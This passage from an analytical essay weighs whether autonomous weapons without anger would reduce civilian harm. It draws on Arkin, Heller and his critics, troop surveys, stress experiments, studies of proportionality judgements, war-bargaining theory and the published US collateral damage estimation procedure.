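4. It picks the least harmful of the remaining options. If none remains, the weapon stays locked.

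Arkin's team tested a prototype in simulation. One scenario followed a real incident in Afghanistan in 2006, when an American drone photographed a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. The commanders let them go because their rules prohibited attacks on cemeteries. The simulated robot had the same rule and also held its fire. A robot would follow that rule just as strictly after an ambush, when a human commander might look for an exception. But someone has to set how much civilian harm each target justifies, which is the exchange rate *w* from the bridge example, and the governor will apply that value even if it is bad.

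Arkin, the best-known advocate of leaving anger out of the machine, later added a substitute for guilt, because guilt can make people more careful after a mistake. He and his colleague Patrick Ulam gave the robot a variable called guilt, which works without the robot having to feel anything. The variable rises when an attack does more civilian harm than the software predicted. As it passes set levels, the robot loses the use of its weapons for the rest of the mission, starting with the most destructive.

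Arkin also became more cautious about what he promised. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he wrote that robots could outperform soldiers in narrow military situations, but "not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, and held that a human must always bear responsibility for its use.

### A point that critics concede

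John Arquilla, a defence analyst at the US Naval Postgraduate School, made the case with fewer reservations. He told The New York Times in 2010 that his artificial intelligence would commit fewer ethical lapses than a human force. The newspaper paraphrased him as arguing that weapons controlled by software "will not act out of anger and malice". A columnist called him one of the most dangerous men in the world in a hostile piece carried by the University of Southern California. She or he objected that software makes mistakes and that such weapons would make wars easier to start, but did not dispute the point about anger.

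Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, wanted states to halt work on autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. But his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council also says that robots would typically not act out of "revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear". He added that robots do not rape, and that they would not torture unless somebody programmed them to. He also noted that the conduct of human soldiers, the usual standard of comparison, is not always very good.

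Heyns doubted that machines had the other qualities a decision requires, such as common sense and a grasp of what people intend. He expected a weapon's ability to obey the law to depend on its task. A weapon that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might obey it, while one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. Some of his doubts concerned the sensors of 2013, which engineers have since improved, but his doubts about machines judging the value of a target do not depend on sensors.

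Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, restated the argument in 2023 with much more support from psychology. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he accuses critics of comparing machines with an ideal soldier who does not exist. One of these critics is Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons. It imagined a frightened mother running after her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. It argued that a human soldier could recognise that she was afraid and that the children were playing.

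In Heller's more realistic version, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours and has recently seen a close friend die, and the boys are fifteen. This soldier may well mistake the mother's fear for anger and shoot. Heller argues that being able to judge well is very different from actually doing so, and concludes that autonomous weapons will in time obey the laws of war better than soldiers ever have. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) also objects that a robot without feelings has no compassion. That would be a loss even if Heller were right about anger.

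### What soldiers in Iraq admitted

Much of the evidence about anger comes from a survey of American troops in Iraq that the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team (2006) carried out in August and September 2006. For the first time, the team asked troops how they treated civilians. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating them, which meant stealing from a civilian, damaging property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking someone (Wood 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*).

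The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports on a sample of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. It quotes the Army's acting surgeon general, who said that soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels. She said the same of soldiers who had seen heavy combat or had screened positive for a mental health problem.

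The 10 per cent is a rough figure. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) report that 13 per cent of soldiers said they had damaged property unnecessarily and 6 per cent said they had hit or kicked a civilian. These numbers fit the official summary only if hardly any of the Marines reported doing either.

All of these figures depend on what people chose to admit. Some will have kept quiet, and if angry soldiers were more willing to confess than calm ones, the survey exaggerates the link with anger. These questions were also about kicks and broken property, which may have different causes from killings or the choice of targets.

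The link also does not prove that anger caused the mistreatment. Heavy fighting makes soldiers angry and also sends them into more houses, where they meet more civilians. A soldier may also be angry because he has mistreated someone. Warner and colleagues tried to separate some of these influences in a later survey of 421 soldiers from one brigade, though they did not measure anger. Depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and time spent outside the base were each associated with mistreatment. When the researchers analysed these together with combat exposure, only combat exposure remained a statistically significant predictor.

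Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013), in *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, came closer to measuring the link between anger and misconduct. Aggression had the strongest association with unethical conduct (a coefficient of 0.30), followed by witnessing atrocities (0.14), fighting (0.13) and post-traumatic stress disorder (0.04). But aggression is not the same as anger, and a soldier who kicks civilians is aggressive almost by definition, so part of the association may be circular.

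Suppose anger does double the rate of mistreatment. If three soldiers in ten are very angry and the overall rate is 10 per cent, about 7.7 per cent of the calmer soldiers and 15.4 per cent of the angry ones mistreat civilians. Calming all the angry soldiers would bring the overall rate down to 7.7 per cent, so more than three-quarters of the mistreatment would remain. Even if every soldier were very angry, calming them all would only halve the rate.

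Arkin's own list of explanations for war crimes includes revenge for heavy losses and an overpowering sense of frustration, but also poor training, unclear orders, weak leadership and pressure to produce a high body count. Replacing soldiers with robots that feel no anger would not stop a general from applying that pressure.

Training might reduce mistreatment more cheaply than robots. In the winter of 2007–08, American commanders in Iraq had officers spend 60 to 90 minutes discussing clips from films such as *Platoon* with their soldiers. Warner and colleagues surveyed one brigade before and after the training. The share of soldiers who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36 to 59 per cent. The share who admitted hitting or kicking fell from 6.1 to 3.3 per cent, but that drop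 could be due to chance.

There was no untrained group for comparison, and the soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted. Still, the second group had seen somewhat more combat, which should have made its answers worse. Heller thinks armies can do almost nothing to remove bias from soldiers' judgement in combat. These results suggest that soldiers' behaviour is easier to change than he implies, but they do not refute him, because the training dealt more with conduct than with split-second perception.

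### Fear, exhaustion and the trigger

An experiment can show what causes an error because the researcher controls who is under stress. Heller cites a number of them:

| Who took part | What they faced | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Army Rangers and Navy SEALs | Simulated combat with little sleep, extreme weather, hard exertion and verbal abuse | Vigilance, reaction time, reasoning and memory all suffered, by more than alcohol intoxication would cause |
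| Experienced infantry | High anxiety | Shooting accuracy fell by 20 to 40 per cent |
| Active-duty infantry | A realistic shooting course under high stress | They shot at more targets, both friends and enemies |
| Police officers | High anxiety, with suspects who either held a gun or were surrendering | Wrong decisions almost doubled, to nearly 20 per cent |
| Soldiers | A demanding mental task lasting 49 minutes | They were 16 per cent more likely to shoot at a target by mistake |
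| Norwegian cadets | Extreme lack of sleep | 59 per cent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not identify as combatants |

These effects are large, and they concern the kind of decision that gets civilians killed. In the police experiment, anxious officers shot about one in five surrendering suspects. A machine that does not tire or fear for its life has an advantage in making such decisions.

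But these experiments tested fear, exhaustion and overload. None was designed to make people angry or gave them anything to avenge. For anger, Heller relies mainly on findings from general psychology that angry people tend to ignore new information, take more risks and blame people who had nothing to do with the original offence. He also cites a finding that angry American soldiers were more likely to kick civilians and damage their property. This probably comes from the 2006 survey, since it closely matches the questions asked there.

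The effects of sleep loss on moral judgement are also less clear than its effects on marksmanship. *Battlefield ethics training*, a paper on using ethical scenarios in field exercises, cites studies in which people short of sleep were worse at noticing that a moral question had arisen. In another study, they took longer to decide, but their decisions were no worse.

### The airliner that was climbing

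On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off and flew towards it. The ship's combat system correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The captain had a few minutes to decide, and he shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

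The Navy's inquiry attributed the misreading to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. Arkin uses the case as his example of scenario fulfilment. Heller calls it *confirmation bias*, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Heller also cites a study according to which the crew had more than once raised the possibility that the aircraft was civilian.

A program reading the ship's own data would have got the altitude right, but it might still have fired. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used, was heading for a ship in combat, and did not answer warnings. If the program's rules had allowed it to shoot at such an aircraft, the passengers would have died anyway. The crew acted out of fear of being hit, not revenge. An Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship the year before, killing 37 of its sailors.

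People who are in no danger make similar mistakes. In August 2021 an American drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military expected a suicide attack from a car of that make and model. The strike came three days after a bombing killed thirteen American troops, so anger may have played a part, but the Air Force general who investigated blamed confirmation bias. In 2015 American forces attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Afghanistan. They took its arches as a sign that it was a Taliban base, although arches are common in the region.

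Heller also describes a simulation in which naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. They gave too much weight to early information, ignored how common each kind of aircraft was, and remembered the evidence that supported their conclusion. Software could help with all of this by tracking how many innocent buildings have arches, or how many cars match a description. Its advantage would come from keeping better records, and a calm person with the same figures would have it too.

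### Voters and leaders who want revenge

Anger may matter more when a country is deciding whether to fight at all. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow classified the motives of the states that started 94 wars since 1648. About a tenth of the motives he found were revenge, and more than half were the pursuit of standing. His figures depend on his own reading of leaders who seldom admitted to either motive, but they fit McNaughton's memorandum on Vietnam, which gave avoiding humiliation a weight of 70 per cent.

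The evidence that revenge influences support for war is stronger for voters. Peter Liberman and Linda Skitka (2017) found that Americans who wanted revenge for the attacks of September 2001 were more likely to support invading Iraq, after allowing for how threatening they thought Iraq was. Iraq had not carried out the attacks, so this looks like anger directed at the wrong target. Rachel Stein (2015) found that democracies with the death penalty were more likely to start international conflicts than those without it. She treats the death penalty as a sign of a vengeful public, but countries that keep it differ from the others in many ways, which could also explain the result.

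Jennifer Lerner and three colleagues (2003) ran an experiment on a national sample of nearly a thousand Americans soon after the 2001 attacks. They made some participants angrier about terrorism and others more afraid of it. The angrier group then gave lower estimates of the risk of future attacks. Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, the experiment is better evidence than a survey would be that anger changes what people believe. It is harder to say which group's estimates were closer to the truth.

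A calm adviser, human or machine, could correct an angry public's estimate of the risks, but could not correct a wish for revenge in the same way, because that wish concerns what the war is for. If voters want to punish an enemy and are willing to make sacrifices to do it, a program that weighs costs and benefits on their behalf has to count the punishment as a benefit or overrule them. Many people would want the program to overrule the voters, but they would be relying on a moral view about revenge, which the program's lack of feeling does not provide.

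### How many deaths are too many?

If anger were the main reason people weigh civilian deaths differently, calm experts should roughly agree. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, tested whether experts agree on proportionality. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academic experts in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens. Each read two military scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate.

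The researchers looked for three signs of reliable judgement: experts should reach similar answers, respond to relevant facts, and not be swayed by irrelevant influences. The academics and officers responded well to relevant facts and, unlike the ordinary citizens, understood the principle in the abstract. But they did not come close to agreeing on how many deaths were acceptable. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

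The participants were answering a questionnaire, so the heat of battle did not cause their disagreement. Sulitzeanu-Kenan described the missing quantity as a coefficient that turns military value into a permitted number of deaths, and said that "Nobody can actually say what this number should be". This coefficient is the *w* discussed earlier. The experts knew which facts should affect the answer but had no shared value for *w*.

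Other experiments point to influences that have little to do with battlefield anger. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* tested 331 legal experts on targeted killings and found that their judgements responded to relevant facts but also varied with their ideological preferences. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch asked 2,204 people in five experiments whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy target if a bystander would also die. Few approved when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many approved when they did not know who the bystander was. The law, however, requires an attacker who is in doubt about a person's status to treat that person as a civilian.

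Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute who commented on the study by Statman and colleagues, thinks the rule of proportionality should focus on how an army reaches its decision and investigates the harm afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up by three of the study's authors, suggests drawing on virtue ethics, which centres moral judgement on a person's character. Neither proposal provides a number that could be programmed into a computer.

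### Formulas against experts

Disagreement among experts is one of the best arguments for using a formula, and psychologists have compared experts with formulas for seventy years. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the judgement of trained professionals with a simple statistical rule in predicting, for example, which prisoners would break parole and which students would do well. In almost every study, the rule did as well as the experts or better.

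Later research mostly supports him. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that the rules were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Experts were clearly better in only 6 to 16 per cent of the studies. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built statistical models of how each of 29 clinicians usually weighed the results of a personality test. On average, the models diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated. The models had no extra knowledge, but they applied each clinician's own policy every time.

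Meehl also described when an expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a rule predicts, correctly in most weeks, that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Petrov had information of this kind in 1983, when he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. But experts too often think they have such information, and overrule the formula when they should not.

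In all of these studies, the researchers eventually learned the right answer, such as whether a prisoner broke parole. They could therefore test whether a consistent rule was also accurate, which nobody can do for a rule that sets how many deaths a bridge is worth.

An invented example shows how the two can differ. Three commanders consider the same target and would accept at most 2, 5 and 11 civilian deaths. Suppose that the right answer is 5. Statisticians often measure error by squaring each miss and taking the average:

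- The commanders miss by 3, 0 and 6, so their average squared error is (9 + 0 + 36) / 3 = 15.
- A program that always answers 6, the commanders' average, misses by 1, so its squared error is 1.
- A program that always answers 12 misses by 7, so its squared error is 49.

Both programs are perfectly consistent, but one is much better than the commanders and the other much worse. Only someone who already knows that the answer is 5 can tell which is which. Consistency removes the scatter around an average but leaves any error in the average. It can also spread that error. If thousands of strikes use the program that answers 12, no cautious commander will answer 2 and make people wonder why the answers differ.

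Consistency has some value even when nobody knows the right answer. It is unfair for a family's chance of surviving to depend on which officer is on duty, or on whether that officer lost a friend last week. A program with a fixed *w* would end that unfairness, and outsiders could at least argue about the value of *w* because it is written down.

### From the roadblock to the cabinet room

Arkin said his argument was mainly about conduct during war, not the decision to start one. Most of the evidence has the same limit. In the shooting experiments, people decided within seconds. Each decision had a correct answer, because the suspect either had a gun or did not, and the researchers could repeat the test hundreds of times.

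We can infer very little about a cabinet choosing between war and a ceasefire from evidence that anxious policemen shoot too soon. The cabinet may have weeks to decide, and its members are usually in no immediate danger and have advisers who disagree. Their errors are more likely to come from false assumptions about the enemy than from the physical effects of anxiety, and they may never learn whether another choice would have turned out better.

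In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock analyzed tens of thousands of predictions he had collected from 284 experts on politics and economics. Simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than the experts. This suggests that governments should trust confident advisers less, but it does not show that a program can foresee the course of a war. Assuming that current conditions will continue gives correct predictions in most years but fails when a war breaks out.

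Governments also have remedies for anger that soldiers lack. Heller reports that telling people to suppress their emotions does not work, and that the only promising method is to change the circumstances in which they choose. He dismisses this method for soldiers because they cannot choose the circumstances of combat. A government can often change the circumstances of its decision by delaying it or by asking people who were not attacked to check the reasoning.

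## What restraint is lost when feeling is taken out?

Arkin left pity and grief out of his robot along with anger and fear, and no family will mourn the robot if it is destroyed. Critics say that the emotion argument includes the harm that anger does but leaves out the harm that other feelings prevent. Pity may stop a soldier from firing, and a government may stay out of a war altogether because it fears losing soldiers and facing their families.

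### A man holding up his trousers

George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot, but wrote that he held his fire partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot Fascists, but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature". Shany and Shereshevsky retell the story in *Programmed to Obey* (2025) because the laws of war allowed Orwell to shoot. A robot with orders to attack enemy soldiers, and no rule to spare a man in that state, would have fired.

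In a passage that Heller quotes, Human Rights Watch accepts that fear and anger would not sway autonomous weapons, but calls compassion "a key safeguard against the killing of civilians". The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus is more concerned with enemy soldiers. He argues that as long as a person has to fire the weapon, that person can choose not to, and he considers this freedom essential to staying human in war.

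The first of Heller's three replies is that the law does not require compassion. Nobody may deliberately attack civilians, so a soldier who spares one is only obeying the law. A soldier may kill an enemy fighter at any time unless the fighter has surrendered, been captured or been wounded too badly to fight. Heller is right about the law, but most people who value compassion are making a moral claim. His reply shows only that a robot would not break the law merely by lacking pity.

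Heller argues that anger and other negative emotions do far more harm than compassion does good. A crew bombing from 25,000 feet cannot see anyone to pity, and compassion cannot prevent mistakes. He cites an estimate that 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification. He also cites a count of 20 places where armed groups or governments were each intentionally killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.

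If most civilian deaths come from misidentification, better recognition of targets would save more people than any change in what soldiers feel. A pilot who believes he is bombing fighters has no reason to show mercy and need not be angry. The count of massacres is limited evidence because it leaves out everyone soldiers could have killed but did not. Heller also notes that about 90 per cent of American soldiers in Vietnam fired at the enemy in combat. That suggests that holding fire was uncommon, but we can't tell from it whether the others felt pity, froze or had nothing to shoot at.

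Heller's last reply is that compassion can mislead. At Anzio in Italy in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring day and had forgotten that he was exposed. They frightened him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed, since the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German might later have executed prisoners. But he might also have deserted or surrendered the next week. The soldiers could not know what he would do, so these possibilities gave them no better reason to kill him than to spare him.

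Suppose an army meets 1,000 enemy soldiers whom it may lawfully kill and 1,000 civilians whom it may not. Human troops spare 100 of the soldiers out of pity and kill 50 civilians in anger or by mistake. Robots spare none of the soldiers and kill 20 civilians, so 30 fewer civilians and 100 more soldiers die. The robots do better by the standard of the law. But anyone who counts an enemy soldier's life as more than three-tenths of a civilian's would prefer the human troops, unless the soldiers they spared went on to kill others. Better data could correct the numbers spared and killed, but how much a soldier's life counts relative to a civilian's is a value judgment, like *w* in the bridge example.

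### Atrocities without rage

The political theorists Renic and Schwarz make a different objection to the emotion argument in *Crimes of Dispassion*. They accept that rage, fear and hatred have led soldiers to murder innocent people, but point out that some of the worst killing in modern history was orderly and its organisers treated it as a task to complete. In the Boer War, British forces swept the countryside in planned drives, measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and cleared women and children off the land. The Nazi camps classified prisoners with coloured triangles. In Vietnam, the use of body counts rewarded American units for killing people they had barely identified.

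To explain how ordinary people take part in such killing, Renic and Schwarz use the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described three processes that weaken moral restraint:

- **Authorisation.** Someone in authority orders or tacitly approves the violence, and those who carry it out stop treating the decision as theirs.
- **Routinisation.** The organisation divides the work into small technical tasks, so that there are fewer moments when anyone has to ask whether it is right.
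- **Dehumanisation.** The victims become a category, and the usual rules about killing people no longer seem to apply to them.

Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen deference to authority, the division of killing into separate tasks, and the dehumanization of targets. Operators will defer to a computer whose workings they don't understand, as they might to a senior officer. Programmers, commanders and operators will each do only part of the task. The software will identify a person as a pattern in data that resembles other patterns labelled "enemy".

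They see signs of this in the American drone programme, even though people still fired the missiles. The government first justified the strikes as attacks on confirmed, high-level terrorists, but standards fell as the strikes became routine. An intelligence source said that analysts stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector". President Obama later said that the machinery had become too easy to use, and that he had imposed reforms to remind everyone that "this isn't target practice".

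These cases show that atrocities do not require rage, but they are weaker evidence that removing rage would make atrocities more likely. Renic and Schwarz chose examples of organised killing that went badly, and they acknowledge that armies have always used systems, including the laws of war. They also say that autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide. Their examples also involved hatred. Kelman thought that long-standing hostility, often racial, contributed to mass killing, although he did not consider it the main cause. Obama's reforms can support either side. He responded to a loss of restraint by adding rules, which a machine could follow, but he did so because the ease of the killing troubled him.

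Dawes (2022) makes a related argument in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, written for Article 36, a nonprofit that works to reduce harm from weapons. Dawes, who has studied war criminals from the Second World War, reports that decades of research have found no personality traits that distinguish perpetrators from people who have committed no serious offence. He attributes atrocities mainly to the systems around soldiers, such as training that teaches contempt for the enemy, and notes that software can reproduce the same contempt when its training data reflects it.

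This is a good answer to anyone who blames war crimes on a few cruel men, but a weaker one to Arkin and Heller, who worry about what exhaustion and anger do to ordinary soldiers. Dawes's more damaging point is that most harm to civilians comes from accumulated mistakes and "collateral damage", and from institutions that come to see such harm as normal. If he is right, war crimes committed in anger are a small part of the problem that machines are supposed to solve.

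Dawes also argues that distance makes killing easier. Soldiers who meet an enemy face to face may notice that he is young, frightened or wounded. The Pentagon called a program for estimating civilian casualties "Bugsplat", which Dawes takes as a sign of how people on a screen lose their individuality. An autonomous weapon increases the distance, because whoever launches it may never see the target. Heller starts from the same observation about remote warfare but concludes that most modern killing already leaves little compassion to lose. Both could be right about different soldiers, since replacing a bomber crew would remove much less restraint than replacing an infantry patrol that meets villagers every day.

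### The exchange at Harvard

The online edition of the Harvard National Security Journal later ran a symposium on Heller's article, with one commentary by Schwarz and Renic and another by the legal scholar Marta Bo. Heller answered both in May 2025. Part of the dispute is about how well machines work. Schwarz and Renic argue that military AI is trained on limited and sometimes unsuitable data, and fails when the battlefield differs from that data. They also checked some of Heller's evidence. He had supported his confidence in machine vision with a company's claim of 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects. To show that machines can tell real guns from fake ones, he had cited a product said to identify weapons with "nearly 95% certainty". That figure came from a promotional video for a device that scans for hidden weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

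Even if that figure is correct, most of the people a scanner flags may be unarmed when few people in the crowd carry weapons. Suppose that 10 people in a crowd of 1,000 are armed, and that the scanner correctly classifies 95 per cent of both the armed and the unarmed. It will flag 9 or 10 armed people and about 50 unarmed people, so roughly five out of every six people it flags will have no weapon. This error is more dangerous in an autonomous weapon, which might fire on the people flagged, than in a scanner at a mall, where a guard can search them.

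Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, concedes that companies exaggerate and that nobody knows what autonomous weapons will be able to do in ten years. But he says his argument doesn't depend on the weapons reaching a fixed standard, because it allows a state to use one in a given situation only if the state can show that the weapon would obey the law at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks autonomous weapons may meet this test soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He also expects machines to improve faster than people, because machines can train on far more situations and no army can expose recruits to a realistic fear of death.

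The other part of the dispute would remain even if both sides agreed on every test result. To Schwarz and Renic, it matters that a machine has no conception of the value of life or the horror of a violent death. Heller asks how that lack would lead to more violence. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, he writes, it would be wrong to reject them for not understanding what they were doing. He says that he and his critics disagree about "means, not ends", and that his prediction, unlike theirs, could turn out to be false.

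Heller is right that Schwarz and Renic do not say what evidence would change their minds. His own prediction could be disproved, but his view that fewer civilian deaths and less unnecessary suffering are what ultimately matter is a moral judgement, as theirs is, and no trial of a weapon could confirm it. So the disagreement is also about ends, at least for anyone who thinks a person should decide whether to kill even if more people die as a result. That objection is more about the dignity of the people killed than about restraint.

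Heller also assumes that obeying the law is the best available way to reduce suffering in war. He admits this is not obvious, because the law authorises as much violence as it restrains.

### Declining to kill and refusing orders

Shany and Shereshevsky argue from a gap in the laws of war, which permit attacks on lawful targets but never require them. They assume, for the sake of argument, that machines will obey these laws at least as well as people do. Human armies leave many lawful targets alone because someone feels pity, gets distracted or sees no point in attacking. An army of autonomous weapons could use all the force the law allows against every lawful target, all the time. No soldier would be there to decline, so the people under attack could not hope to be spared that way.

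Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument, and that engineers might one day build weapons that hold back as people do. The second concession may weaken their case more than they acknowledge. A commander can already tell an autonomous weapon to attack tanks and ignore lone soldiers, and so exercise some of the restraint in advance. Designers could even make a weapon spare one lawful target in ten at random. Its targets would then have some hope of surviving, but few people would think that this restored the restraint Orwell showed in Spain. Shany and Shereshevsky want to protect a person's choice, and the lives spared are only part of its value.

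They are less worried about software that recommends targets, because the soldier who receives a recommendation can still decline it. They think a soldier who chooses to trust the computer has still made a choice, even under heavy pressure. This is a low standard, because someone with a few seconds to approve a strike has the formal power to refuse but little time to notice a reason to.

Duncan Purves and two fellow philosophers argue that a machine without moral judgement cannot resist an immoral order as a soldier might. Heller replies that engineers could build the ban on attacking civilians into the weapon so that its operator could not override it. Arkin had proposed requiring special permission from two people to change such rules. Heller also thinks soldiers' ability to refuse is worth little in practice because, given how many civilians armies deliberately kill, he considers soldiers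 far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them.

Soldiers have a bad record of refusing orders to commit atrocities, but it is hard to estimate how often they refuse, because massacres leave evidence and there is no trace of an order that an officer never gave because he expected his men to refuse it. Even after the ethics training in Iraq, about two in five soldiers did not say they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian. Nearly all the Soviet missile crews who received a false combat alert in the 1970s ignored it, but that order looked like a mistake, and ignoring such an order is easier than defying a superior who means it.

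A built-in ban would stop a vengeful lieutenant's unlawful order more reliably than his sergeant would. It would give much less protection against a government that wanted a massacre, because that government would choose the two people with permission to change the rules. With human troops, the government would have to persuade or frighten thousands of people into taking part. Governments have often managed that, as Renic and Schwarz's examples show, but it takes time and creates witnesses, whereas a software change could reach every weapon at once.

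### Would cheaper wars be more frequent?

Fear and grief may prevent the most deaths before a war begins, by giving governments a reason to negotiate. In *Blood and robots*, the political scientist Gartzke (2019) examines what happens when remotely piloted and automated weapons take soldiers out of danger. States use violence to conquer, taking what they want, or to compel, hurting an opponent until it gives way. Fighting also reveals how strong each side is and how much it is willing to suffer. Because war harms both sides, they would usually be better off agreeing at the start to the settlement they will reach at the end. They often fail to agree because each can bluff about its strength and its willingness to suffer.

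Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 points to each, and each would lose 20 points by fighting a war over it. Country A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, but Country B wrongly believes that A's chance is only 30 per cent.

- Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 points to A.
- B expects 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50 points from fighting, so it would let A have up to 50.
- Any settlement that gives A between 40 and 50 points suits both, and they can avoid war.

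Now A replaces its soldiers with robots, and its cost of fighting falls to 5 points. Fighting is then worth 55 points to A, but B still offers no more than 50, so they go to war. Neither country has become angrier or less well informed. B's mistake did not lead to war before because A's higher cost of fighting made B's offer worth accepting.

Gartzke expects wars in which machines replace soldiers to be more frequent and less decisive. A country that loses only machines reveals little about how much it is willing to suffer, so its opponent has reason to keep fighting and find out. Gartzke also fears that the opponent, with no soldiers to kill on the battlefield, will attack civilians to inflict losses that matter. He points to Somalia in 1993, where the deaths of eighteen Americans persuaded President Clinton to withdraw. A country that sends robots to spare its soldiers shows its enemies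 how much it dislikes losing people.

No war has yet taken place without human combatants, so Gartzke reasons from theory and partial cases such as drone strikes and air campaigns. He also qualifies his forecast by allowing that the weaker side may give in without a fight when the other side's robots are plainly superior. Automation may then move wars to new places more than it increases their number.

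Heller says the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they could make it easier to go to war, and he thinks critics understate it. They usually say that voters in a democracy turn against a war when their own soldiers die. Heller adds that voters also dislike killing foreign civilians. He cites experiments in two Western countries in which support for military action fell as the civilian death toll rose, even when the victims belonged to another religion or the operation was more likely to succeed. A weapon that spared both soldiers and civilians would weaken both reasons for staying out of a war, so the objection becomes stronger if machines do kill fewer civilians because they lack anger and revenge.

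Heller still does not think this justifies a ban. High-altitude bombers, drones, long-range rockets and even sniper rifles also protect the people who use them, so the same reasoning would condemn most weapons of the past century. A ban would also apply to a country defending itself. Ukraine would have to send soldiers to die where machines could have fought, to make leaders elsewhere more reluctant to attack. Two legal scholars he cites compare this to holding the soldiers hostage.

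The danger is not new, since earlier weapons also reduced the risk to soldiers, but each of them left some soldiers exposed. Machines that could replace a whole ground force would remove much more of that risk at once. Whether civilians would be better off overall depends on how much the machines reduce civilian deaths in each war and how much more often wars happen. If autonomous weapons cut civilian deaths in an average war by 40 per cent, total civilian deaths would still rise once wars became more than two-thirds more frequent. Nobody has measured either effect. A legislature could restore some of the lost restraint without banning the weapons, for instance by requiring a vote to send machines to fight wherever the government would have needed one to send troops.

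## Can anger enter a calculation through its settings?

A person must tell Arkin's ethical governor how much civilian harm each target justifies. Armies have written down such numbers for more than twenty years. A *civilian-casualty limit* is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike is forbidden or needs a more senior person's approval. The software will apply the limit in the same way whether the person who chose it was calm, frightened or grieving.

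### How analysts estimate the deaths

*Collateral damage estimation* is the procedure for predicting civilian harm before a strike. The American version appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to the armed forces. In outline:

1. **Target.** Officers confirm what the target is and that the rules allow them to attack it. If they can't, the process stops.
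2. **Weapon effects.** Analysts draw a hazard zone around the target, sized to the weapon, and look for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it.
3. **Precautions.** If they find any, they try a different weapon, a fuse that buries the warhead before it explodes, or another aiming point, and draw a smaller zone.
4. **Occupants.** If buildings still lie inside, analysts estimate how many people are in them from the floor area and a table of typical population densities by day and by night.
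5. **Estimate.** They multiply by a casualty factor, which for people indoors is 1 near the explosion and 0.25 farther out. Then they add up the buildings.
6. **Approval.** They compare the total with the limit. A strike above it goes to the secretary of defense or the president, unless they have delegated the decision.

The casualty estimate for each building is (affected floor area in square feet / 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor). A hypothetical two-storey house has 3,000 square feet of floor, half of it inside the zone and close enough to the explosion for a casualty factor of 1. If four people per 1,000 square feet are at home at night and two by day, the estimate is 1.5 × 4 × 1 = 6 casualties at night and 3 by day. With a limit of 5, the analysts would approve only a daytime attack, but with a limit of 10 they would approve either.

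At this stage analysts call a strike "low" if its casualty estimate is within the limit and "high" if the estimate is above it. The night attack is therefore "high" under a limit of 5 and "low" under a limit of 10, although the same people are asleep in the house. A careful commander can see this because the casualty figure appears beside the label, but the label sounds like a measure of danger when it also depends on the chosen limit.

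### The same estimates under three limits

Suppose, as an invented example, that analysts have prepared three strikes and expect them to kill 2, 12 and 25 civilians.

| Limit per strike | Strikes permitted | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | One | 2 |
| 15 | Two | 14 |
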